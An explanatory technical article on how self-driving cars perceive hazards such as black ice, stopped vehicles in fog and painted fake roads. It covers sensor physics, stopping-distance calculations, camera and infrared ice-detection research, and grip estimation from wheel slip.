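# What self-driving cars must perceive: icy roads, stopped vehicles in fog, and painted fake roads

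## What the car must detect, and how far ahead

In a self-driving car, sensors and software do some or all of the driving. Cameras, laser scanners and radar observe the surroundings. Software identifies the road and whatever is on it, predicts how other road users will move, and controls the steering, throttle and brakes. Weather has long been a weak point. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) describes a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan that stopped running whenever rain or snow kept its windscreen wipers going continuously. Three hazards are particularly easy for a self-driving car to miss: ice that looks like wet or dry asphalt, stopped traffic in fog, and pictures or paint that imitate a road.

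Ice reduces a car's grip, often without changing how the road looks, and software that searches only for obstacles will not detect it. Grip, or the friction coefficient µ, is the maximum force a tyre can exert along the road divided by the load on the tyre. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) gives values of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt, 0.4 to 0.5 for wet asphalt, 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow and 0.1 to 0.2 for ice. *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces*, an older Finnish paper by Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola that went online in 2022, reports that a layer of ice 30 micrometres thick, thinner than most human hairs, can cut grip dramatically. Drivers call such a thin, clear layer black ice because the asphalt shows through it. The paper also compares two neighbouring Finnish roads at about −6 °C in light snow. Grip in the wheel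 tracks was below 0.40 on one and above 0.60 on the other because of some extra salt.

In clear air, a camera can detect a stationary lorry from far away. In fog, droplets scatter the light, so the lorry blends into the background until the car is close. Fog also weakens lidar badly, but affects radar much less. Fog thickness is usually measured by visibility, the greatest distance at which a dark object can be distinguished from the background. Stopped traffic is the worst case because the car approaches it at its full travelling speed.

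A painted road shows a camera something that is not there. A large photograph of a road, fixed to a wall, sends the camera much the same light as a real road would. Paint on a real road can trace a lane that leads off it, and an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a vision system give a wrong output, may have the same effect without looking like a lane to a person. Milder versions occur naturally. Zhang and colleagues mention mirages over hot asphalt and reflections in the windscreen, which a camera that cannot measure depth can hardly tell from real objects. This hazard is difficult to handle because the image can be perfectly sharp, whereas a foggy image at least shows signs of its poor quality.

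### What each sensor measures

A camera focuses light onto a grid of pixels, each of which records the brightness and colour arriving from one direction, so it measures direction very finely but does not measure distance. Neural networks trained on labelled images draw boxes around the objects they recognise and give each a class and a probability. Only the camera can read a sign, a brake light or a painted line. The software has to compute how far away things are, a step known as depth estimation. It can compare the views of two cameras, follow how the image shifts as the car moves, or use learned cues, such as perspective and the usual size of a car, which a good picture of a road also reproduces.

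Lidar sends out pulses of laser light, usually in the near infrared, and times their return. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to an object. For an object 50 m away, the round trip takes a third of a microsecond. Repeating this in many directions produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works as well at night as by day. It measures the shape of a wall regardless of what is painted on it, but it cannot detect the colours of a traffic light.

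Radar does something similar with radio waves, typically at frequencies between 24 and 77 GHz. Many units transmit continuously while sweeping the frequency up or down, and the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies gives the travel time, and so the distance. Radar also measures speed directly. It uses the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency that a moving object causes, as *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) explains. At 77 GHz, a car approaching a stationary object at 100 km/h receives an echo about 14 kHz higher than the wave it sent. But radar's resolution is coarse, so it separates neighbouring objects poorly and conveys little of their shape. Speed can't distinguish a stopped car from a roadside sign either, because both approach at the same speed.

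*You Shall Not Pass* (2025) gives ranges in good conditions of about 200 m for radar and lidar and about 250 m for cameras. These are the distances at which the sensors can pick up something at all. The range that matters for safety is the distance at which the whole system reliably recognises a given hazard in given conditions, which can be far shorter. None of the three sensors measures the road's grip.

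Most designs combine several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the surroundings, a method engineers call sensor fusion. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), drawing on work by Cassel and colleagues, recommends assessing which capabilities and failure conditions the sensors cover together, rather than counting them and treating each as a spare for the others. For example, radar may still register an echo when fog blinds the camera, but it replaces only part of what the camera did because it can't detect lane markings.

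### Who watches the road, and within what limits

How much a missed hazard matters depends on whether a person is also watching. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, commonly called driver assistance, the system steers and controls the speed while a human supervises at all times. The system is expected to recognise only some objects and events, and the driver must spot the rest. At Level 4, or driverless operation, the system performs the entire driving task within set limits. If something fails or the car reaches those limits, the system must bring it to a stable stop without help, a state the standard calls a minimal risk condition. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only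 for a moment and then returns control to the driver.

Those set limits are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), from the British standards body, provides a checklist for describing one, which includes icy surfaces, mirages, fog and stationary vehicles. BSI (2025) has since revised the document into a guide to ISO 34503, the international standard that grew out of it.

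One worked example in the 2020 edition is a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, where the vehicles could drive on wet surfaces and through shallow standing water, but not on ice. Black ice can look exactly like the wet surface that the domain permits, so the rule protects people only if the car, or someone responsible for it, can tell the two apart. BSI therefore requires an automated driving system to monitor both itself and the conditions around it, but allows a safety operator to watch the conditions during trials. SAE International says that even a Level 5 car, which by definition has no design domain, might have to pull over and wait in conditions such as glare ice and white-out snow.

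The sensor part of this monitoring is degradation detection, a system's ability to recognize when its own sensors no longer see well enough. In an investigation of Tesla, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect a degraded state in poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) adds that the alert must give the driver enough time to respond. A driverless car has no driver to alert, so it must slow down or stop when it detects the degradation.

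### The stopping distance

How far ahead the car has to recognise a hazard follows from simple mechanics. Suppose it travels at speed v when a stopped vehicle first becomes detectable. Sensing, computing and building up brake pressure take a time t, during which the car covers v·t at undiminished speed. Then it brakes. The greatest force the road can exert on a car of mass m is µmg, where g is the acceleration of gravity, about 9.8 m/s². Over a braking distance d that force must remove the car's kinetic energy, ½mv². Setting µmgd equal to ½mv² gives d = v²/(2µg), and the mass drops out. The stopping distance is therefore

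s = v·t + v²/(2µg)

and the car is safe only if s is no greater than its detection range for that hazard. With a delay of half a second, the numbers come out as follows.

| Speed | Grip (µ) | Travelled during the delay | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 0.7 (dry asphalt) | 14 m | 56 m | 70 m |
| 100 km/h | 0.1 (smooth ice) | 14 m | 394 m | 408 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.7 (dry asphalt) | 7 m | 14 m | 21 m |
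| 50 km/h | 0.1 (smooth ice) | 7 m | 98 m | 105 m |

A detection range of 200 m is ample for a car travelling at 100 km/h on dry asphalt, but on smooth ice the car needs about twice that, which exceeds its sensors' range even on a clear day. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola assume less slippery hard ice, with a friction coefficient (µ) of 0.20, and still calculate a braking distance of about 200 m from 100 km/h. The stop takes over 14 seconds, which they think few people would believe without experiencing it.

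Half a second is a fairly optimistic delay. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) allows one second. Classifying and tracking a new road user may take 0.4 seconds or less of that, and the rest covers the other steps until the brakes respond. At 100 km/h, the car travels another 14 m in the extra half second. This adds a fifth to the stopping distance on dry asphalt but only about 3 per cent on ice, so faster computers do little to shorten the stopping distance on ice.

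The formula also describes an emergency stop on a level road with every wheel braking at the limit. A 5 per cent downhill gradient hardly matters on dry asphalt, but at µ = 0.1 it halves the deceleration and doubles the braking distance. A car also shouldn't plan to brake at the limit every time it meets a queue. *The missing link* (2021), a safety argument for a lidar-based detector, requires the system to detect a stopped vehicle early enough for the car to brake comfortably and stop 4 m behind it. At an illustrative 3 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 133 m before counting any delay, whereas the 70 m in the table is the bare minimum for an emergency stop.

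### Missed hazards and phantom braking

A vision system assigns a probability to each object it detects, and the car brakes only if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is low, the car brakes for shadows and bridges (phantom braking), and the driver behind may run into it. With a higher threshold, the car recognises real hazards later or misses them altogether.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) base this choice on the stopping distance. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), ran five vision models on the camera images and averaged the probabilities. The car needs 25.55 m to stop on dry asphalt with a one-second reaction time. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was within that distance of the sign and stay above 0.75 from then on. Fog and a low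 sun impaired recognition most across 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction, and 1,056 harsher ones. Recognition also worsened with distance, and on a slippery road the car must recognize the sign from farther away. The test is lenient in one respect, because they used the dry stopping distance even in the runs with rain and puddles, although they calculated that a µ of 0.25 would lengthen it to about 51 m.

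A car must keep recognising an object after it starts to brake, because it can stop braking if recognition lapses. *The missing link* lists three errors that would cause this: losing the stopped car entirely, placing it outside the lane, and judging it to be moving. At motorway speed, a half-second interruption in braking lengthens the stopping distance by up to 14 m.

The same trade-off applies to grip, though less visibly. According to *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (2026), current emergency braking systems assume the road is dry to avoid false alarms. At 100 km/h, a system that always assumed smooth ice would brake for a stationary vehicle 408 m away, nearly six times the distance needed on dry asphalt. But if a car starts braking only 70 m away, which is enough on dry asphalt, and the road has a friction coefficient (µ) of 0.1,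 it will still be travelling at about 93 km/h when it hits the vehicle.

### From the range of sight to the speed

A car cannot choose its grip or the weather, but it can choose its speed. Setting the stopping distance equal to the detection range R and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((µgt)² + 2µgR) − µgt

A car that detects an obstacle 50 m ahead and starts braking half a second later can stop in time from at most about 83 km/h at µ = 0.7 and 34 km/h at µ = 0.1. The table extends the calculation to other ranges and to packed snow.

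| Detection range | µ = 0.7 (dry asphalt) | µ = 0.3 (packed snow) | µ = 0.1 (smooth ice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 34 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 57 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 100 m | 122 km/h | 82 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 200 m | 177 km/h | 118 km/h | 70 km/h |

A car that recognises hazards 100 m ahead on smooth ice can safely go no faster than one that recognises them 20 m ahead on dry asphalt. In fog that cuts its detection range to 50 m, a car travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road will hit a stopped lorry at about 60 km/h, even with its brakes fully applied.

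The car therefore needs current values for µ and R as well as the positions of other vehicles, and neither value is a fixed property of the vehicle. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) treats both as conditions for choosing an adequate speed. Outside influences can severely reduce a sensor's detection range from the best case given on its data sheet. The shortest possible stopping distance depends on the brakes, the tyres and the state of the road. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) describes estimating grip with a car's own sensors as a long-standing problem in vehicle engineering.

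A car that always assumed the worst would not need estimates, but it would drive too slowly for anyone to accept. A car with a 200 m detection range that always allowed for smooth ice could never exceed 70 km/h, even on an empty, dry motorway. In town it might have to drive even more slowly. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* calculates the speed of a car on a street with a 50 km/h limit as it passes a parked camper van that somebody might step out from behind. The car has to start slowing about 20 m before the van, and for a short stretch its permitted speed drops below 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace.

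The right value of R may also depend on direction. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* summarises work by Ye and Wang, who used the geometry of the slip road to derive the distances and angles a car's sensors must cover when it joins a motorway. R also depends on the hazard. A camera that detects a lorry at 200 m may recognise a wall with a road painted on it only at 20 m, or never. The safe speed for that wall depends on the lower figure, but the car cannot tell from the image that the lower figure applies.

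The simplest response to such uncertainty is a fixed rule that lowers the top speed in bad weather. BSI gives the example of a system allowed to drive at 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph (64 km/h) in rain. The lower speed cuts the braking distance to a third if the grip stays the same. If the rain has frozen to smooth ice, a car at 40 mph still needs about 172 m to stop.

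## Recognising ice before the wheels reach it: the Finnish camera experiments and infrared sensing

### How black ice forms, and why it looks wet

Black ice forms when a thin film of water freezes on a road whose surface has cooled below 0 °C. On a clear night the road radiates heat to the sky and can become several degrees colder than the air above it, so a wet road can freeze while a car's outside thermometer still shows 2 or 3 °C. The water may be rain, or snow that melted in the afternoon, ran across the lane and refroze after sunset. It may also be dew, which settles once the surface is colder than the dew point, the temperature at which the air's moisture starts to condense. If the surface is already below freezing, frost forms instead, and passing tyres can press it into a clear glaze.

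Bridges freeze early because cold air flows both over and under them, and no ground beneath supplies stored heat. Shaded stretches also freeze early. Ice can therefore begin and end within a few metres, and general weather data indicate only a risk. Malmivuo (2013) compared road sensors for the Finnish Transport Agency in *Optisten kitka- ja lämpömittarien vertailututkimus 2013*, and checked thermometers on moving cars against seven roadside weather stations. Their readings of the road's temperature differed by about 1 °C, which near freezing can be the difference between water and ice. They differed partly because a station measures a single spot, which may be in the sun while the road around it is in shade.

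An ordinary camera records little difference between a wet road and an icy one. Water and ice bend light almost equally (their refractive indices are about 1.33 and 1.31), so a smooth layer of either reflects about 2 per cent of the light that strikes it from directly above. Both are colourless in thin layers, and both fill the pores of the asphalt, which makes it darker and glossier. Snow is far easier to recognise because its many grains scatter light in all directions and make it white.

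### The Finnish slipperiness model

The Finnish Geospatial Research Institute (FGI) has developed a model that estimates the grip at every point of the road in a camera image. *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data* (Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Earlier camera systems made one estimate for a whole image or for small regions of fixed shape, which gave only a coarse picture of a road where clear wheel tracks run through slippery snow. FGI did this work within Roadview, a European project on automated driving in bad weather. It sends its research car out when black ice and sleet cover the roads.

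The car, called ARVO, carries a colour camera, three thermal cameras and a lidar with 128 beams. The readings used to train the model come from a separate road-surface sensor, which shines lasers of three wavelengths onto the road and measures how much light returns. It estimates the thickness of any water, ice and snow, then calculates the grip, probably from those thicknesses, though the manufacturer has not published the formula. Vaisala's data sheet for the *Mobile Detector MD30* (2021) specifies 40 readings a second and a mounting height of 20 to 110 cm. In the laboratory, the sensor measures layers of water or ice up to 2 mm thick to within 10 per cent.

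This sensor cannot measure the road far ahead, but the car soon drives over the road its camera has just photographed, and the sensor then measures a line of points along the car's path. The researchers later used satellite positioning and motion data to calculate where each point had appeared in the earlier image. They kept the points within 50 m of the camera and discarded any hidden by an obstacle. This gave each image a narrow strip of grip readings. In 18 days of driving, mostly around Helsinki and partly in Western Lapland, the car covered 1,538 km and produced 237,067 such samples.

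A neural network learned from these samples to predict the grip, along with the thickness of water, ice and snow, for each pixel. Each type of sensor has its own encoder, a part of the network that extracts patterns from its images, and a shared decoder combines the results. Training reduces the error

E = (1/N) Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ)²

together with a similar term for the three thicknesses. Here yᵢ is the sensor's grip reading at pixel i, fᵢ is the network's prediction, and N is the number of pixels that have a reading. The weight wᵢ is greatest close to the car. Without it, the distant road would dominate, because most readings fall there although the image shows it in less detail.

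Pixels outside the strip do not affect the error. The network can still make predictions for them because it applies the same filters across the whole image, so patterns learned in one place can be detected elsewhere. In many images the predicted map follows the edges of snow and the clear wheel tracks. But the network tends to smooth out sudden changes in grip, and its performance in the neighbouring lane, where the sensor rarely measured, is unclear. It also failed to predict the low grip of an area of deep water.

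The next table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight. The test set comes from different stretches of road than the training data, but from the same days. A network might therefore learn to associate a certain kind of light with a slippery day, so Maanpää and colleagues also tested it on three separate drives.

| Input | Test set | Drive 1: dark, snowfall | Drive 2: snowy, daylight | Drive 3: wet, slushy |
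|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.059 | 0.104 | 0.150 | 0.106 |
| Thermal cameras | 0.077 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.136 |
| Lidar intensity | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.094 |
| All three | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.099 |
| Standard deviation of the measured grip | 0.201 | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.159 |

The last row is roughly the error of a model that always predicts the average grip for that column. The network's error is less than a third of that on the test set. Its advantage shrinks on the separate drives, and on the snowy drive the colour camera alone does slightly worse than predicting the average. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, since nobody knows a drive's average grip in advance, and the network did recognise the general conditions. But it was much worse at finding differences in grip within a drive, which matter most for detecting a patch of ice on an otherwise good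 road.

### Learning from estimates of grip

These errors measure how far the network's output is from the road-surface sensor's reading, which is also an estimate of grip. Maanpää and colleagues consider an accuracy of 0.1 an optimistic assumption for that sensor in general, although it may do better in clear, constant conditions. An error of that size hardly matters on dry asphalt. If the true grip is 0.72 and the estimate is 0.82, the car needs 55 m to brake from 100 km/h instead of the predicted 48 m. On a slippery road with a true grip of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.2, it needs 394 m instead of 197 m.

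Malmivuo's test shows that optical sensors of this kind can misjudge grip on slippery roads. It compared two older models, Vaisala's DSP310 and the RCM411 from another Finnish company, Teconer, with instruments that calculate grip from hard braking. The cars covered more than 2,500 km and braked over 700 times. In the 50 most slippery measurements retained for the RCM411, grip averaged about 0.18 by braking (converted from the agency's own scale) and 0.27 by the RCM411. Part of the gap may come from patchy roads, because the optical readings were averaged over about 170 m and each braking covered only about 20 m. The DSP310 distinguished very slippery roads more clearly, but its readings were more scattered.

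The two sensors' readings differed even more on what was on the road. Where the tester recorded asphalt that looked bare but was slippery because of thin ice, frost or a dusting of snow, the RCM411 reported ice in 74 per cent of 371 measurements. The DSP310 reported ice in only 7 per cent of 228, snow in half, and a dry, moist or wet road in 29 per cent. The tester judged large stretches by eye, so a reading that differed from his was not necessarily wrong, and he found both sensors particularly helpful for noticing black ice. Even so, a network trained on one sensor's readings would learn to classify ice differently from a network trained on the other's. If a sensor reports some black ice as water, a network trained on its readings will learn the same mistake, and the network's test score will not reveal it.

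A network trained this way also lacks information about the car, because the sensor calculates grip without measuring the tyres. Grip depends on the tyres and their wear, as well as the temperature of the ice. *Self-Supervised Learning of Camera-based Drivable Surface Friction* (Vosahlik, Cech and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by training a camera model on grip estimates calculated from the car's own response during ordinary driving. These labels reflect real tyres on a real road, but their accuracy depends on how well the car can measure grip through its wheels.

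A cautious car could use the lowest plausible grip instead of the most likely one. Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2025), in *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation*, tested five ways of calculating this lower bound from the colour images. The sensor's reading should exceed the bound 95 per cent of the time. One common method runs the network ten times with random parts switched off and uses the spread of the outputs. Its bound held for 89.5 per cent of readings on the test set, but only 67.5 per cent on the wet and slushy drive, because the network was overconfident on a day unlike those in its training data.

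Their own method first estimates the probability that each pixel shows a dry, wet, snowy, icy or slushy surface. It then mixes the grip values typical of those classes:

p(g) = Σ p_c q_c(g)

where p_c is the probability of class c and q_c(g) describes how often each grip value g occurred in that class during training. The resulting bound held for 88.8, 99.6 and 97.7 per cent of readings on the three drives. In return, the range between the lower and upper bounds became much wider, averaging 0.20 on the test set compared with 0.04 for a group of five ordinary networks.

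This approach can fail on black ice, which looks like bare, dark asphalt. Suppose the network gives such a road a 97 per cent chance of being dry and a 3 per cent chance of being icy. The lower bound cuts off the bottom 5 per cent of the mixture, and the icy part makes up only 3 per cent, so the bound stays close to the grip of dry asphalt. The method would protect the car here only if the network gave ice a probability above about 5 per cent.

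### High accuracy on easier classes

The surface classifier inside that method is right 94.9 per cent of the time, but most of the Finnish data show dry, wet or snowy roads. If black ice made up 1 per cent of the test images and a classifier labelled all of it as wet road, its accuracy would drop by only one percentage point. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier recognises black ice.

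Some recent studies of road conditions have no category for ice. In *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning*, Sutter, Sulia and colleagues (2025) trained a system on about 22,000 images from 45 roadside cameras in New York State, combined with weather forecasts. It reached 81.5 per cent accuracy on images from cameras not used in training, a stricter test than new images from familiar cameras. Its weather classes are severe snow, snow, wet, dry and poor visibility, so it could label a road covered in clear ice "wet" or "dry", and the label would look correct. For the poorer images, even the human labellers had to rely on slight differences in the darkness of the road and on weather measurements.

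*Fuzzy-Logic and Deep Learning for Environmental Condition-Aware Road Surface Classification* (Demetgul and Lazarova Molnar, 2025) reports over 95 per cent accuracy in classifying road surfaces as asphalt, damaged asphalt, gravel, damaged gravel or pavement. The 4,000 images come from repeated drives on the same roads around a campus in Karlsruhe. None of the classes is ice, so the result doesn't show whether the method can recognise it.

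*Vehicle Road Grip Estimation using a Front-facing Camera and Temperature Readings* (Gelotte, 2023) includes ice-covered roads and combines camera images with temperature. If a road looks glossy at 10 °C, the car can practically rule out ice. But around freezing, when black ice is most likely to surprise a driver, the car can't use temperature to tell whether the road is icy.

### Separating water from ice with infrared light

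Water and ice look alike in visible light but absorb infrared light differently. Water's absorption peaks at a wavelength of about 1.45 micrometres, and the corresponding peak for ice is near 1.5. A sensor can therefore tell them apart by shining light of several wavelengths onto the road and comparing how much of each comes back. The light passes through the layer of water or ice, reflects off the asphalt and passes through the layer again, so a fraction e^(−2αd) survives, where d is the layer's thickness and α is its absorption coefficient. Several wavelengths are needed because, at a single wavelength, a thin layer of a strong absorber can return as much light as a thick layer of a weak one.

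This works even for very thin ice. A film of ice 30 micrometres thick can already cut grip sharply, as the Finnish measurements in the previous section showed. At a wavelength of 1.45 micrometres, a film of water that thick absorbs roughly 15 per cent of the light as it passes through and back. At 903 nanometres, the wavelength of ARVO's lidar, the same thickness of water or ice absorbs less than a thousandth of the light.

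Doing this from far away is difficult. The MD30 sits at most about a metre above the road. A camera covers more of the road, but *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) explains that the silicon in ordinary camera chips is not sensitive enough above 1.1 micrometres. Short-wave infrared cameras generally use indium gallium arsenide instead. Interest in using them in cars has so far centred on other hazards. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026) tested one for detecting vehicles. As the test car approached the end of a tunnel, glare overwhelmed the colour camera while infrared detection remained fairly stable. Detecting ice depends on accurately comparing brightness at several wavelengths on a surface viewed almost edge-on, rather than on the clear outline needed to detect a car through glare.

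Lidar reaches much farther than the MD30 and records how strongly each pulse returns. Dry asphalt scatters the pulse in all directions, including back to the sensor. A smooth film of water or ice reflects most of it away from the car, while snow returns a great deal. In the Finnish experiments, lidar intensity alone matched the colour camera on the test set and beat it on all three separate drives. But thin films absorb so little at 903 nanometres that the signal depends largely on how smooth and white the surface is, and smoothness doesn't distinguish ice from water.

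Ariram, Pekkala and colleagues (2024), in *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded lidar images of the same roads in Oulu in October and January. Both snow and painted road markings appeared bright. They suggest also using lidar intensity to find patches of ice and snow, but don't report how accurately it detects ice. Intensity can be ambiguous, since a bright patch could be paint and a dark one could be a puddle.

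### Polarised light

Light normally vibrates in all directions across its path. After reflecting from a smooth surface, it vibrates more strongly in one direction, an effect called polarisation. Rough, dry asphalt produces little of this effect, so a camera with polarising filters can detect a glossy road. Ojala and Seppänen (2023), in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation*, list this among the established optical techniques for monitoring roads.

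Polarisation is of limited use in a moving car because reflected light is completely polarised at only one angle, about 53° from the vertical for water and slightly less for ice. A camera 1.5 m above the road sees the surface at this angle only 2 m ahead. At 50 m, its line of sight is more than 88° from the vertical, and the light reflected from a smooth film is only about 5 per cent polarised. The angles for water and ice are also so close that polarisation alone mainly separates glossy roads from dry ones. Telling ice from water requires another clue, such as bubbles or cracks in the ice.

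### Heat, and wheel tracks on snow

Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that the road itself emits, at much longer wavelengths, so they need no light. They could in principle show whether the surface is below freezing, but the cameras on ARVO recalibrated themselves during the drive, which shifted the scale of their readings. The researchers adjusted every image so that the readings from a sample area of road always had the same average and spread. This preserved the contrast between snow and bare road but discarded the absolute temperature, the most useful clue to black ice. That loss may help explain why thermal images gave the largest errors of the three sensors. Adding them to the colour images did not reduce the error on the test set.

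Contrast is also enough to find the tracks of earlier vehicles, which drivers follow when snow hides the lane markings. In *Tracking the Invisible*, Yang and Bos (2026) trained a network to do this. Compacted snow holds heat differently from loose snow, so tracks that hardly show in a colour image can stand out in a thermal one. The training method resembles the Finnish one. The car followed existing tracks, and the researchers projected its later wheel positions back into earlier images as labels. They marked the tracks in the oncoming lane by hand.

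The network missed 79 per cent of the track pixels with colour images alone, 45 per cent with thermal images alone and 24 per cent with both. About three quarters of the pixels that the combined version marked as track were correct. It processed 26 images a second on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for driving. However, the data set has only 951 original images, and Yang and Bos caution that it may not represent ice crusts or melting slush. The network also finds where other vehicles have driven but does not measure grip. If traffic has polished packed snow into ice, the clearest track may be the most slippery part of the road.

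### Radar at higher frequencies

*Theoretical Study on Recognition of Icy Road Surface Condition by Low-THz Frequencies* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2021) calculates how an icy road would reflect radio waves at frequencies well above the 77 GHz of today's car radars. At 140 GHz, ice is nearly transparent to radar, while liquid water absorbs it strongly. The number that describes this absorption is about 0.01 for ice and between 4 and 6 for water.

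The available measurements are of ice far thicker than black ice. Meng and colleagues checked the ice part of their model against another group's experiment, which sent a radar signal straight through a slab of ice in a climate chamber at −7 °C. As the ice grew from 2 to 6 cm, the share of the signal that passed through fell from about 63 to 16 per cent. A film of 30 micrometres is more than 600 times thinner than the thinnest of those slabs, and much thinner than the 2 mm wavelength at 150 GHz, so it would barely change the signal. The road in the calculation is frozen soil, although they expect the method to extend to asphalt and concrete. For thin ice on asphalt, the absence of liquid water may be a more promising sign. If other sensors detect a glossy film and the radar detects no liquid, the film is probably ice. This would need testing on a real road, at the shallow angle of a car's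 forward-facing radar.

### How far ahead is far enough

The Finnish model was trained on readings no more than 50 m away, a distance a car covers in 1.8 seconds at 100 km/h. That is far too short if the whole road is icy, because the car would need about 400 m to stop. The car needs less warning of an icy patch on a dry road because it can brake before reaching the ice.

To slow from 100 to 50 km/h before reaching the icy patch, a car with a half-second delay and comfortable braking at 3 m/s² must recognise the ice about 110 m ahead. Even braking fully on dry asphalt with a grip of 0.7, it needs 56 m, including the delay. If it recognises the ice at 50 m and brakes comfortably, it will still be doing about 85 km/h when its wheels reach the patch.

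Doubling the range is hard because a camera sees the distant road almost edge-on. From a height of 1.5 m, a patch of ice 5 m long fills nearly 3° of the camera's vertical field of view at a distance of 10 m, but only 0.16° at 50 m and 0.03° at 110 m. A lens with a narrower view would enlarge the patch, but the ice would look just as much like water. The three-wavelength method can tell the two apart, but the MD30 does so from about a metre away. For now, it is safer to slow down on a glossy road when the temperature is near freezing than to wait for a sensor to confirm the ice.

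## Measuring grip through the wheels and sharing it: Volkswagen's connected cars in the winter of 2026

Ice reduces a tyre's grip even when a camera can't distinguish it from water. When a car accelerates or brakes, its wheels turn slightly faster or slower than the road passes beneath them, and the difference depends partly on grip. Cars with anti-lock brakes already have wheel-speed sensors, so a manufacturer can collect these measurements from millions of cars without adding hardware. Each measurement describes the road already under the car, so it usually comes too late to help that car, but it may warn the cars behind.

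### Slip and force

Engineers call the mismatch slip. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, define it as

κ = (Rω − v)/v

where R is the wheel's radius, ω its speed of rotation and v the car's speed. A freely rolling wheel has almost no slip, and a locked wheel has a slip of −100 per cent.

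A common model treats the tread as a brush. Its bristles stick to the road and bend, and at first the force they exert grows in proportion to the slip. As the slip increases, some of the bristles lose their hold and slide, so the force rises more slowly. Once they are all sliding, the force has reached its maximum, the grip multiplied by the load on the wheel. For a car driving straight ahead, the version that Zhou and colleagues use gives

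F/N = x − x²/(3µ) + x³/(27µ²), with x = Cκ/N

where F is the force along the road, N the load on the wheel and C the stiffness of the tyre. The formula holds until x reaches 3µ, and from there on F/N stays at µ. The table shows the force as a share of the load for a tyre whose stiffness is 20 times the load, a plausible round figure.

| Slip | Dry asphalt (µ = 0.7) | Smooth ice (µ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
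| 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 0.095 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.096 |
| 2% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The two surfaces are easy to tell apart at 2 per cent slip but almost identical at 0.1 per cent. A car cruising at a constant speed stays near the top of the table, where slip is low. At 100 km/h, a typical car needs a force of about 3 per cent of its weight to overcome air and rolling resistance. If all four wheels share this force equally, they slip by 0.15 per cent on dry asphalt and 0.17 per cent on smooth ice, a difference in speed of about 4 mm per second. A tyre a tenth less stiff would slip by 0.17 per cent on dry asphalt too, and stiffness varies with temperature, wear and inflation pressure. An error of 1 mm in a wheel radius of 320 mm shifts the calculated slip by 0.3 percentage points, many times the difference between asphalt and ice.

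Braking makes the task much easier. When the car brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², the same tyres slip by 1.8 per cent on dry asphalt. On smooth ice the car cannot slow that quickly, and the wheels start to lock. In *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control*, Svensson and Törngren (2021) assume, based on earlier research, that a car can estimate its grip to within 0.025 once the tyres use more than half of the available force. On dry asphalt with a grip of 0.7, that means braking at over 3.4 m/s², harder than most everyday braking. On smooth ice 0.5 m/s² is enough. So a car can often detect ice by braking lightly, but it rarely brakes hard enough to measure the grip on a good road.

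### Classifying the road while cruising

A car on a motorway may go many kilometres without braking. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, a June 2026 study by researchers at the tyre maker Goodyear and the University of Illinois, looks for signs of grip in small fluctuations in a car's signals during ordinary driving. The researchers drove an electric car on winter tyres for nearly 10 hours on snow and ice and 20 hours on dry or damp roads, mostly public ones. The car recorded its signals 100 times a second, and an optical sensor supplied the labels. The researchers left out wet roads, partly because they couldn't measure how deep the water was.

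The researchers trained two models. One is a set of decision trees that uses four quantities calculated over four seconds: the ratio between the speeds of the driven and undriven wheels, and the typical sizes of the slip, the slip's rate of change and the car's acceleration. The slip's rate of change was the most useful. The other model is a neural network that receives two seconds of 13 raw signals, including the speed and torque of every wheel. The trees correctly classified 92 per cent of the snow and ice samples and 98 per cent of the dry and damp ones, compared with 89 and 99 per cent for the network.

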